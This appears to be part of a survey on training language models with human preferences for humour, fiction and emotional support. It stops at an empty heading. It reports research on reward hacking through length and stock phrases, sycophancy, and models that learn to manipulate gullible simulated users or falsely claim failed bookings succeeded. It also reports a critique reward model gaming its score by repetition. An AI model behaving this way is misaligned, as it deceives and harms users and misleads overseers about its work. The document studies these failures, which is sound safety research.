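### Humour and the votes of a crowd

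Every week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption, readers submit captions, and visitors to its website rate them as unfunny, somewhat funny or funny. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) released eight years of these ratings, with more than 250 million ratings of over 2.2 million captions, an average of more than 100 per caption.

The researchers found that RLHF and DPO had clear limitations for writing captions, even with this much data. They also found that the GPT-4 and Claude models of the time wrote worse captions than the top human contestants. These results are dated, since they describe models several generations old.

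Later work made more progress on judging jokes. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025), several of the same researchers asked models to pick the funnier of two captions that the crowd had ranked at different levels. They improved the descriptions of the cartoons, added generated explanations of the jokes and fine-tuned on the crowd's preferences. Accuracy rose from 67% to 82.4%, matching the accuracy of renowned human experts. Prompting models to adopt the tastes of particular subgroups made little difference.

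This accuracy depends on how far apart the captions are in the rankings. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) made the task harder by mixing one caption from a contest's top ten with the ten ranked 1,000th to 1,009th, so a random guess is right only 9% of the time. Choosing the best caption is a different skill from writing one. Even if a good judge supplies the reward, the policy still has to write something funny to earn it.

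The crowd rated captions on a three-point scale, so a developer with the individual ratings can also see which jokes divide people and decide whether to reward those jokes.

### Predicting which story readers prefer

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, people write stories in response to a shared prompt, and readers upvote the ones they like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) turned these votes into preference pairs. Early stories have more time to collect upvotes, so the researchers kept a pair only if the story with more upvotes was posted later. They also excluded pairs with similar vote counts. The preferred story was longer in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

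Cleaning the data mattered more than the amount of it. When the researchers trained a small reward model on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule, its accuracy levelled off at 65%. With 1.03 million pairs that followed the timing rule but had no correction for length, it reached 70% and strongly preferred longer stories. The same model did better when trained on the much smaller cleaned dataset.

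The best reward models trained on the cleaned pairs agreed with readers 78% of the time. The best LLM judge without such training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed 73% of the time, and small open models 58–66%. Training a reward model to write out its reasoning before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%. But as in the Echo-N1 experiments, the model with the higher test accuracy may not be the better one to train a policy against. *EnGRICH* (2026) still uses the benchmark as one of its tests of reward models.

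People agreed much less with the trained model about stories written by language models. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their reward model to pick the best and worst for each prompt. The 10 to 13 people who judged each pair chose the story it had picked as best 57% of the time and the other story 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. Fein and colleagues take this as evidence that the reward model generalises, but the best and worst of 64 stories should be fairly easy to tell apart. Part of the fall from 78% may come from comparing stories by similar models, which are probably more alike than stories by different people. Individual readers are also less predictable than the combined votes of many. The lower figure is still more relevant to training, because a model writes all the stories there.

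Upvotes are also biased, because people upvote for social reasons as well as literary ones and because Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. A reward model trained on their votes learns what this group likes.

### Training a model to write stories

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) instead had professional screenwriters compare more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations, each written to fit given characters, an earlier plot and an outline. The screenwriters recorded only their choices, so the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate reasons. They kept the roughly 1,400 explanations in which Gemini chose the same story as the screenwriter regardless of which story came first, and trained a reward model to imitate them. They then used GRPO to improve the reward model's verdicts, training it on the remaining pairs and on extra pairs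 where several language models agreed.

In this second stage, a correct verdict gets a reward of 1.5 if the model's confidence is in the lower half of the batch and 0.5 if it is in the upper half. A wrong verdict gets −1 in the lower half and −1.5 in the upper half. The researchers wanted to correct confident mistakes and avoid overfitting on easy cases. But if the model samples four correct verdicts on a pair, two with high confidence and two with low, the average reward is 1, so the method as written reinforces the uncertain verdicts and discourages the confident ones.

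The finished reward model agreed with screenwriters on 68% of 500 test pairs. This doesn't necessarily make it worse than the *LitBench* models, because a screenwriter's choice between two continuations may be harder to predict than which of two stories a crowd prefers when there is a clear gap in votes. The researchers used the reward model to train a 72-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text. They report that its stories are significantly better overall than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In about a third of test pairs, though, the reward model gives the higher score to the continuation that the screenwriters rejected, and a policy could exploit any consistent error, such as scoring ornate prose too highly.

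Imitating one author's style is a narrower goal and easier to score. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) mainly rewards similarity to a chosen author's prose, but also rewards content and finishing the story at the required length. The researchers trained a separate model for each of four authors. As in EmpRL, the reward compares the model's output with human writing, but a closer match doesn't make a story better than the original.

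### Why the outputs become alike

A model that writes good jokes may still write the same joke repeatedly. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with five requests for a joke about coffee. Each time, the model jokes that the coffee filed a police report because it "got mugged". Researchers call this mode collapse. The model keeps giving a few of its most probable responses, although many others would be just as good.

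The exponential formula for the best policy does not predict this on its own. If several jokes have equal scores, training leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes that raters tip the balance, because people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. A reward model that fits their choices then gives a higher score to more typical text. The explanation uses q, the probability that the starting model gives a reply, as a measure of how typical it is:

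score = true quality + α × ln q

Here α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text. Under the exponential formula, the second part of the score multiplies each reply's probability by q^(α/β). For replies of equal quality, the new probabilities are therefore proportional to:

q^(1 + α/β)

Suppose a model produces three equally funny jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the first joke's share rises to 66%. If α is 0.3 instead, the exponent is 4 and the share rises to 87%. Even a slight preference among raters for the first joke can greatly increase its share when the KL penalty is weak.

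The researchers tested for this preference in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured how typical each response was with two base models, which have had no training as assistants. The more typical response tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, each with a standard error of 0.07. These values can't be used directly in the exponent above, because the test averaged ln q over the tokens in a response, while the formula uses the total. A response that was more typical by one standard deviation had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful, which is a probability of about 59%. With β at 0.1, an odds ratio of 1.42 becomes 1.42^10, or about 33.

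The test has two weaknesses as evidence for what causes mode collapse. First, clear, well-organised text may be both more typical and more helpful without being more correct, so some of the apparent bias could be a preference for better writing. Second, HelpSteer's raters judged helpfulness rather than fiction or jokes. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories from *LitBench* and found that the winning stories often contained a twist or surprising humour, and that many losing ones felt dry. People who read fiction for pleasure may want more surprise than paid raters do.

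Not every trained model loses variety. In the caption study, variety rose after DPO and fell when the researchers sampled several captions and kept the one with the highest score. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can also produce more variety than the text they are meant to match, depending on the model and the data. But where raters prefer typical text, collecting more of their judgements doesn't remove the problem, because it only measures the same preference more precisely.

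### Getting the variety back

The remedy in *Verbalized Sampling* requires no training. The user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of a single joke. Even the most typical answer to this request contains several jokes, whereas the most typical answer to a request for one is a particular joke. The table shows the average variety of the outputs, measured by an automatic score from 0 to 100 based on differences in meaning and by human ratings from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

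| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 11.4 / 1.90 | 22.2 / 2.74 | 30.0 / 1.83 |
| A list of five | 18.3 / 2.07 | 29.6 / 2.76 | 58.8 / 2.93 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 / 2.39 | 34.7 / 3.06 | 62.5 / 3.01 |

Most of the gain for jokes comes from asking for a list, whether measured by people or by the automatic score. For stories, people noticed almost no improvement until the prompt also included a request for probabilities. The basic version of the method somewhat lowered quality ratings from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though less for larger models. Variants that used step-by-step reasoning or several turns avoided this drop on the larger models. All versions take longer to produce a single usable answer.

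If the method works as its designers think, trained models still contain the variety that they no longer show. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) supports this. When the researchers asked models to choose among options that should have been equally likely, more than 94% of calls returned the same option, even though the models could describe the intended distribution. On some prompts, the odds favoured one option by more than a million to one, too much for the usual randomness setting to overcome. The researchers attribute this loss of variety to training models to follow instructions.

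Developers can also change the training itself. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several methods. DivPO selects good but rare responses for the preference pairs, CRPO adds rewards for novelty and surprise, and Spectrum Tuning trains on many valid outputs for the same task. Rewarding novelty may lead a model to write strange jokes instead of funny ones, since strange jokes are easier to produce.

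The loss of variety is harder to notice in emotional support than in jokes. A bereaved user sees one reply and can't tell that thousands of others have received nearly the same words. A stock phrase of sympathy is typical text almost by definition, so a bias towards typical text rewards it even when no rater thinks it especially kind. Asking the model for five replies with their probabilities would help a developer who wants varied training examples, but it would be odd to expect a user in distress to do this.

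### Votes, rubrics or written principles

Training on people's preferences has worked best for predicting an audience's taste, which people can express more easily than explain. Fine-tuning on the crowd's votes made models much better at judging captions, while describing subgroups' tastes in a prompt barely helped. For stories, the trained reward models beat the best prompted judge by five percentage points. This approach needs thousands of carefully cleaned judgements, and there is stronger evidence that it can rank finished work than that it can improve new work.

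Rubrics work best when experts can list what a good response should contain, as in medicine, where rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues improved training. Such a list is harder to write for fiction. Fein and colleagues tried several prompts for their judges, including some that listed qualities such as imagery, tension and originality, and used the best one for each family of models. A judge's verdict was more likely to match the readers' choice when its explanation discussed the plot, but most other features of the explanations had little connection with accuracy. A rubric can therefore list reasonable literary qualities without capturing what makes readers prefer a story.

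Written principles suit a quality that the developer has to choose, such as character, because audience votes can't determine what an assistant's values should be. Maiya and colleagues showed that written principles can change a small model's manner, and that the change can last even when a prompt is written to undo it. But the teacher model must already be able to play the character, and the principles don't give developers a way to test whether the student has learned more than the tone. For example, the loving persona is supposed to care about all living beings, but none of the tests checked whether it would steer a user with mice in his shed away from glue traps.

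## Experiments on how models exploit a reward

The empathy experiments could not show exactly where a higher score stopped meaning a better reply, because there was no true score for comparison. Researchers can create an artificial true score by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They train a smaller reward model on the large model's choices, optimise responses against the smaller model, and measure how the large model's score changes.

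### Measuring overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, always preferring the response it scored higher. The researchers then optimised a policy against each proxy both with reinforcement learning (PPO, mostly without a KL penalty) and with best-of-n selection, which samples n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

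They measured how far the policy had moved as d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score rose and then fell, and two formulas fitted the curves well:

best-of-n: gain in gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, it peaks at d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10. The table compares this case with a worse proxy, for which β = 0.25. Both sets of constants are illustrative.

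| d | KL divergence | Responses sampled (n) | Gain, β = 0.1 | Gain, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 2.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 2.5 | −1.25 |
| 10 | 100 | 7 × 10^43 | 0 | −15 |

With the worse proxy, the result peaks at about 150 sampled responses and then gets worse, though the proxy's score keeps rising. The result would also peak with the better proxy, but only after more responses than anyone could sample.

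In reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at a distance of d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at e times that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gain peaks at d = 2.7 and reaches zero at d = 7.4. Reinforcement learning also needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL budget that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their curves peaked later and higher. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its score peaked at almost the same distance. Proxies of every size did barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. This matters for anyone planning to train compassion on a few hundred expert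 judgements.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot explain why the gold score falls, since it would only slow the rise in true quality. If the noise had half the variance of quality, two-thirds of each extra point of proxy score would reflect a real improvement. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, for which the patterns it learned no longer predict quality.

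If so, fresh judgements should help, and the formula gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose a policy moves a distance of 4, with α at 1 and β at 0.5. It gains 1.2 if it is trained against a single reward model throughout. If developers retrain the reward model after each unit of distance, the policy gains 1 in each of the four stages, for a total of 4. This assumes that retraining leaves the constants unchanged and that the distances add up, neither of which the researchers tested.

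### Why a stand-in may understate the problem

In this experiment, the gold model is right by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup leaves out a second gap, between the labels and what people want. That gap may be small for a request to reformat a list but is probably large for consolation. If raters favour flattering replies, a gold model trained on their choices will score those replies higher too. A policy that learns to flatter would then improve on both the proxy score and the gold score, so the curves would show no overoptimisation.

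The gold model also applies one fixed standard, whereas real raters disagree about whether a grieving person needs reassurance or candour. No single curve could show whether a policy has gone too far for all of them. The gold model and the proxies were the same kind of network, so they may share errors that a person wouldn't make. However, the proxies were very small, and a developer today could use a reward model much larger than any of them.

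In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the measurement with newer models and tested how much the amount of preference data matters. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. The prompts came from a public collection that covers code, mathematics and many other topics. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 responses per prompt.

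Their theory treats the task as picking the best item from a pool of responses whose true qualities follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL divergence of K can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This limit is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The amount of data sets a second limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of that many normal draws is only about σ√(2 ln 2M) above average. The lower of the two limits applies, so the largest useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and ten times as much data raises it by only about 2.3.

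In the experiments, the highest gold score closely followed √ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. This formula explained 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy, compared with 57% for a straight line, though ln M without the square root fitted almost as well. If the gain is proportional to √ln M, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. Collecting more of the same judgements is therefore a slow way to make a reward safer to optimise.

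The pattern also held when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels. But that noise was random variation around one agreed ranking, not a difference in preferences. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested their formula on human preferences or on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments instead of a gold model to measure performance. Performance followed the same formula as in Gao's reinforcement learning runs.

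### Length and stock phrases

Echo-N1's replies grew to the maximum length under a reward model that had learned to favour long ones. Gao and colleagues also saw optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Lambert describes the typical result as verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful.

Some of the *RLVER* policies settled on stock phrases, which are an even easier way to exploit the reward. A single sentence of sympathy can raise the score of almost any reply to an unhappy user.

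Subtracting points for length discourages padding, but it also penalises useful detail. Suppose a reward model has learned to add half a point for every 100 words. Subtracting half a point per 100 words cancels that bonus, but a reply that uses 100 words to explain what to ask the care home loses as much as one that uses them to repeat its condolences. PERM's bystander penalty was meant to be more selective, using a judge to look for padding. In the experiments on DPO-like methods, a correction for length didn't reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and policies kept close to their starting model, relied more on simple features such as length.

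A KL penalty is a more general defence, but in Gao's experiments it did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. It only allowed the policy to reach a higher proxy score at that distance, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings. If it holds more widely, developers still have to know when to stop training, and they can't tell that from the reward.

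An ensemble scores each reply with several separately trained reward models and penalizes replies whose scores vary widely. For example, three reward models might give a formulaic reply 2.0, 1.9 and 0.4, and a more thoughtful one 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. The formulaic reply has the higher average, but the thoughtful one ranks higher if the ensemble uses each reply's lowest score. This protects against mistakes that the models don't share, but if all three learned from the same raters that a certain phrase sounds kind, all three will overrate replies that use it.

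*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies by other groups in which ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking. One of them, by Eisenstein and colleagues, is subtitled "reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles could cause problems particularly for humour and consolation, because reward models are likely to disagree most about unusual replies, and taking the lowest score may discourage an original joke as much as a strange one.

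Miao and colleagues' method, InfoRM, is meant to keep the reward model from learning irrelevant cues. The reward model compresses each response into a small set of numbers before scoring it. It is trained so that these numbers contain as much information as possible about which response the rater preferred, and as little as possible about everything else in the text. If length helps only a little in predicting preferences, the compressed version should leave it out.

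The researchers also found that responses that exploited the reward usually stood out in this compressed form. They measured how far each response lay from those of the SFT model, accounting for how much the numbers normally vary and how they vary together, and added a penalty on this distance to the reward. Unlike the KL penalty, it doesn't penalize changes in wording if the compressed version still looks normal.

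Developers can also use this distance as a warning sign during training. If the compressed version had only two numbers and these were normally distributed, 1% of ordinary responses would have a squared distance above 9.2. If 20% of responses in a training run exceeded that threshold, developers could stop the run and investigate.

Miao and colleagues observed these outliers with four language models and 15 datasets. GPT-4 identified which responses counted as reward hacking and also judged the policies trained with the method to be better. They aimed to match human preferences in general, and the failures they describe include redundancy and excessive caution rather than false comfort. The method might not catch false comfort. Flattery helps predict what raters choose, so a reward model that keeps only predictive information would probably keep it. An ordinary sycophantic reply may also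 resemble what the SFT model already writes, while a blunt but caring one might be an outlier and be penalized.

### Agreement

Agreeing with the user is harder to penalise than length, because it is often the right thing to do. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, documented excessive agreement in five assistants of the time. One of their tests asked for comments on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. The assistants commented more positively when the user said they had written or liked the text, and more negatively when the user said they disliked it. In another test, the user questioned the assistants' answers to factual and mathematical questions, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. Developers have since replaced these models, but the study is mainly of interest for its findings on where the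 behaviour came from.

To find out, the researchers took 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons collected by Bai and colleagues. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or more assertive. A statistical model then used these features to predict the rater's choice and was right on 71.3% of new pairs. A reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data was right about as often, so the features captured most of what a reward model could learn.

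Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which response won. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, though strong optimisation can magnify even a gap of that size.

Sharma and colleagues next tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. In each test, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. To make the sycophantic reply hard to beat, the researchers generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that another reward model scored highest. The Claude 2 reward model scored this reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.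 Crowdworkers also preferred the explained correction overall, but they too became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

The crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up. The gap between the bare and the explained correction is encouraging for compassion because it suggests that part of the apparent preference for agreement is a dislike of curt replies, which a model can avoid while still being truthful.

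Best-of-n selection with the Claude 2 reward model reduced some kinds of sycophancy, but biased feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes increased during reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was already present at the start of reinforcement learning, so human preferences were only one of the causes.

As a simple defence, the researchers had the reward model score each reply after an added exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. Best-of-n selection with this version consistently produced less sycophancy. However, the method depends on whether the reward model can recognise a truthful reply. A request for honesty would help less with a poem, whose quality is a matter of opinion, or with a user who asks whether he was a good son.

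An ensemble of reward models offers little protection here, since every member learns from the same raters. Shapira and colleagues derived a penalty that would stop training from making agreement more common, and they prove that it otherwise changes the trained policy as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence. But the penalty applies equally to justified and unjustified agreement unless the detector can distinguish them.

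*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined Bai's data and two other preference datasets, grading agreement by whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences were often in cases where agreement was appropriate. The study concludes that preference data encourage agreement in some situations, depending on the subject, the user's openness and how the raters worked, but don't teach flattery in general.

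This is a reason not to penalize all validation in emotional support. A woman who blames herself because her baby was stillborn may need to hear that she did nothing wrong, which in most cases would be true, but a man who blames his wife for making him hit her should not be told the same. A reward model would have to judge the claims behind the feelings, and the raters in most empathy datasets had no instructions to do that.

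*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that changes in a rater's state can also bias their choices, and that a reward model can learn this bias and training can amplify it, much as with sycophancy. For instance, someone who has read 50 messages about bereavement in a morning may have less patience with the next one. Developers could check for this by giving raters some of the same pairs early and late in a session.

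### Treating susceptible users differently

The exploits described so far work on everyone, but a policy that knows something about its user can earn more reward by using different tactics on different people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when developers train on users' own ratings, such as a thumbs up or down. These ratings cost nothing, and companies have a commercial interest in pleasing their users.

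The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model already trained to be safe. They had it talk to simulated users, which were also language models, then trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, and repeated the process. The four settings had about 128,000 opening situations in total, and each conversation lasted one or two turns.

In all four settings, harmful behaviour appeared or increased within a few rounds of training. In the setting closest to emotional support, users described a harmful habit or impulse and rated the model highly if it supported them, and models encouraged harmful habits. When users were unsure whether to do something harmful, models left out the risks. When users wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool failed, models claimed that the booking had succeeded. When users asked about politics in a way that revealed their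 views, models endorsed extreme opinions.

Few real users would reward a counsellor for encouraging an addiction, so the researchers made only some of the users in the first setting susceptible. The background information described these users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while advising everyone else properly. The same thing happened without an explicit statement that a user was gullible.

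Targeting susceptible users can raise the reward even when they are a small minority. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and give 1 point for encouragement and −1 for honest advice, while the others do the reverse. Honest advice for everyone earns an average of 0.96, and encouragement for everyone earns −0.96. A policy that encourages only the susceptible users and gives the others honest advice earns 1.00. The extra 0.04 is small, but the policy loses no reward from the other users by gaining it, because they still receive honest advice.

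This makes the behaviour hard to detect. The models' scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often changed little, and with 2% of users susceptible, the differences from the original model disappeared. A test without vulnerable users can't show how a model treats them, so developers would have to examine results separately for lonely, dependent or distressed users instead of averaging over everyone.

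Williams and colleagues also let a trained model reason privately before it replied. Its reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the situation. This is a warning for methods that reward an analysis of the user's feelings, such as PERM and COMPEER, because reasoning that sounds caring can accompany a harmful reply.

Two defences had limited success. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into the training. Even when this data made up 75% of the total, harmful behaviour in the counselling setting declined only a little. The models did better on the standard tests, however, so this defence could make developers more confident without making users much safer.

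The second was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the model being trained stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to flag. In the counselling and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

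This experiment is one of the few to test defences on something close to emotional support, because it uses a counselling setting. Its main weakness is that no real person took part. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward bad advice, and they admit that their setting for harmful decisions is unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can learn to single out susceptible users if they exist and leave clues, but not how many such users a real chatbot has. The same behaviour emerged with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model.

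Ratings from paid workers are safer in one respect. The policy usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. Williams and colleagues note that this protection is weaker when workers judge replies to their own messages, as Bai's workers did. Hiding users' backgrounds from the policy would restore some of the protection, but compassion also depends on that information. For example, a policy could use evidence that a user is isolated to give them the extra help they need or to exploit them.

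### Reward models that write critiques

A reward model that explains its choice gives developers something to check, and in the Echo-N1 experiments such a model was harder to exploit than one that gave only a number. But developers usually train these models by rewarding the right choice between two responses. A guess is right half the time, so a model can be rewarded without a sound explanation. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with human critiques of the same pairs. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right response, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small specialised reward model.

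One of their examples concerns two messages to a friend who has lost his job. The reward model selected the more upbeat message, and its critique was that "I'm so sorry to hear" in the other could sound too sombre. The human wrote that the upbeat message plays down the friend's pain and lacks real empathy. The researchers present the model's choice as correct and its critique as weak, but the human's comments suggest that the choice was also wrong.

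Their solution was to reward the critique too. A wrong choice earned 0 and a right choice earned 1, plus a bonus if the critique made enough of the same main points as the human critique. The reward model learned ways to exploit its own training reward before it was used to train any chatbot.

At first, the researchers measured recall, the share of the human's points that appeared in the critique. The reward model learned to write too many criticisms, since some were bound to match. Its reward rose while its benchmark results fell. The researchers then switched to the F1 score, which also takes into account the share of the model's points that match. If a person made two points and the model made ten, including those two, recall would be 1 but F1 only 0.33, too low for the bonus.

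With longer training, the model also learned to exploit the reward by repeating the same criticism many times. Its critiques became very long and the bonus rose, while its choices got worse. The researchers don't explain how repetition raised the score, but the grader was probably counting repeated points as separate matches. Suppose the model makes one point that matches one of the person's two, along with three that don't. Its F1 score is 0.33. If it makes the matching point ten times and the grader counts every repetition, F1 rises to 0.61, enough to earn the bonus. The researchers told the grader to check for repetition first.

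Adding the critique reward raised the 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy from 71.3% to 73.8% on a general preference test, and by 0.4 to 2 points on three tests of preferences about writing, including *LitBench*. The researchers also trained a policy against the improved reward model for 100 steps. Four LLM judges preferred its answers to those of a policy trained without the critique reward, by 52% to 39% on average, and its answers were shorter. That comparison used general requests, so the writing tests are the only evidence on subjective targets, and they measure only how well the reward model ranks existing texts.

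For compassion, human critiques would supply the reasons that preference pairs leave out. But Wang and colleagues warn that critiques from one population may not suit another with different preferences. A reward model trained to reproduce one group's reasons would also reproduce that group's blind spots, and in more detail than a numerical score could.

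## Experiments on whether warmth costs accuracy

Williams and colleagues' models gave harmful advice because simulated users rewarded it. But a warmer manner might make a model less accurate even when nothing rewards its mistakes. Two research groups have tested this by changing the tone of the replies a model learns from. One attributes the resulting errors to warmth, while the other attributes them mostly to a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests.

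Both main experiments use SFT, without a reward model. They are still relevant to reward training, because rewarding empathy moves a policy towards the same kind of reply.

### Five models trained to sound warmer

For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher collected 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies to be warmer, instructing it to preserve the facts. They asked it to validate the user's feelings and offer reassurance as well as use a friendly tone. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations, so the models may have learned to validate people as well as to sound kind.

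They tested each model before and after this training on 500 questions each about trivia (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and medicine (MedQA), and on 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in their own words and GPT-4o marked the answers. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's web summary of the same title (2026), most models say the claim that coughing prevents a heart attack is a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

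The original models made errors on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points for medicine, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for disinformation and 4.9 for trivia. The average rise was 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between tasks and models.

The researchers then added a sentence about the user to each question, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately." The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. In other versions, the user stated a wrong answer, and the gap was 11 points. Agreement with the user explains only part of that gap, because the gap was already 6.8 points on questions with no added belief or emotion.

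An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), breaks the results down by model. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
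| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The effect of sadness comes entirely from the two Llama models and Qwen. Mistral-Small and GPT-4o lost less accuracy with sad users than on plain questions.

Some accounts of the study confuse percentage points with percentages. The article's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 percentage points. In a press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote "up to 30% less accurate", while Neuroscience News, in *“Warm” AI Chatbots Are More Likely to Lie*, reported that warm chatbots were 10 to 30 percent more likely to make errors. When a sad user stated a false belief, for example, Qwen's accuracy fell from 76.8% to 49.3%, a loss of 27.5 points that made the model 36% less accurate and 119% more likely to be wrong. The abstract's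 range also describes the worse cases, since the average of 7.43 points is below it.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models gave shorter answers, but after adjusting for length, errors still rose by an average of 6.99 points. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and school mathematics barely changed, except that Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before.

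Refusals of ordinary questions may have had a small effect. The researchers left refusals out of the medical error rates, and by the preprint's counts, Llama-3.1-8B declined 708 of 14,000 medical questions before warmth training and only 56 afterwards. If it got all the extra questions it answered wrong, that would add nearly 5 percentage points to its medical error rate. Qwen and Mistral-Small declined more medical questions after training, so refusals can't explain the overall result.

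### Models trained to sound colder

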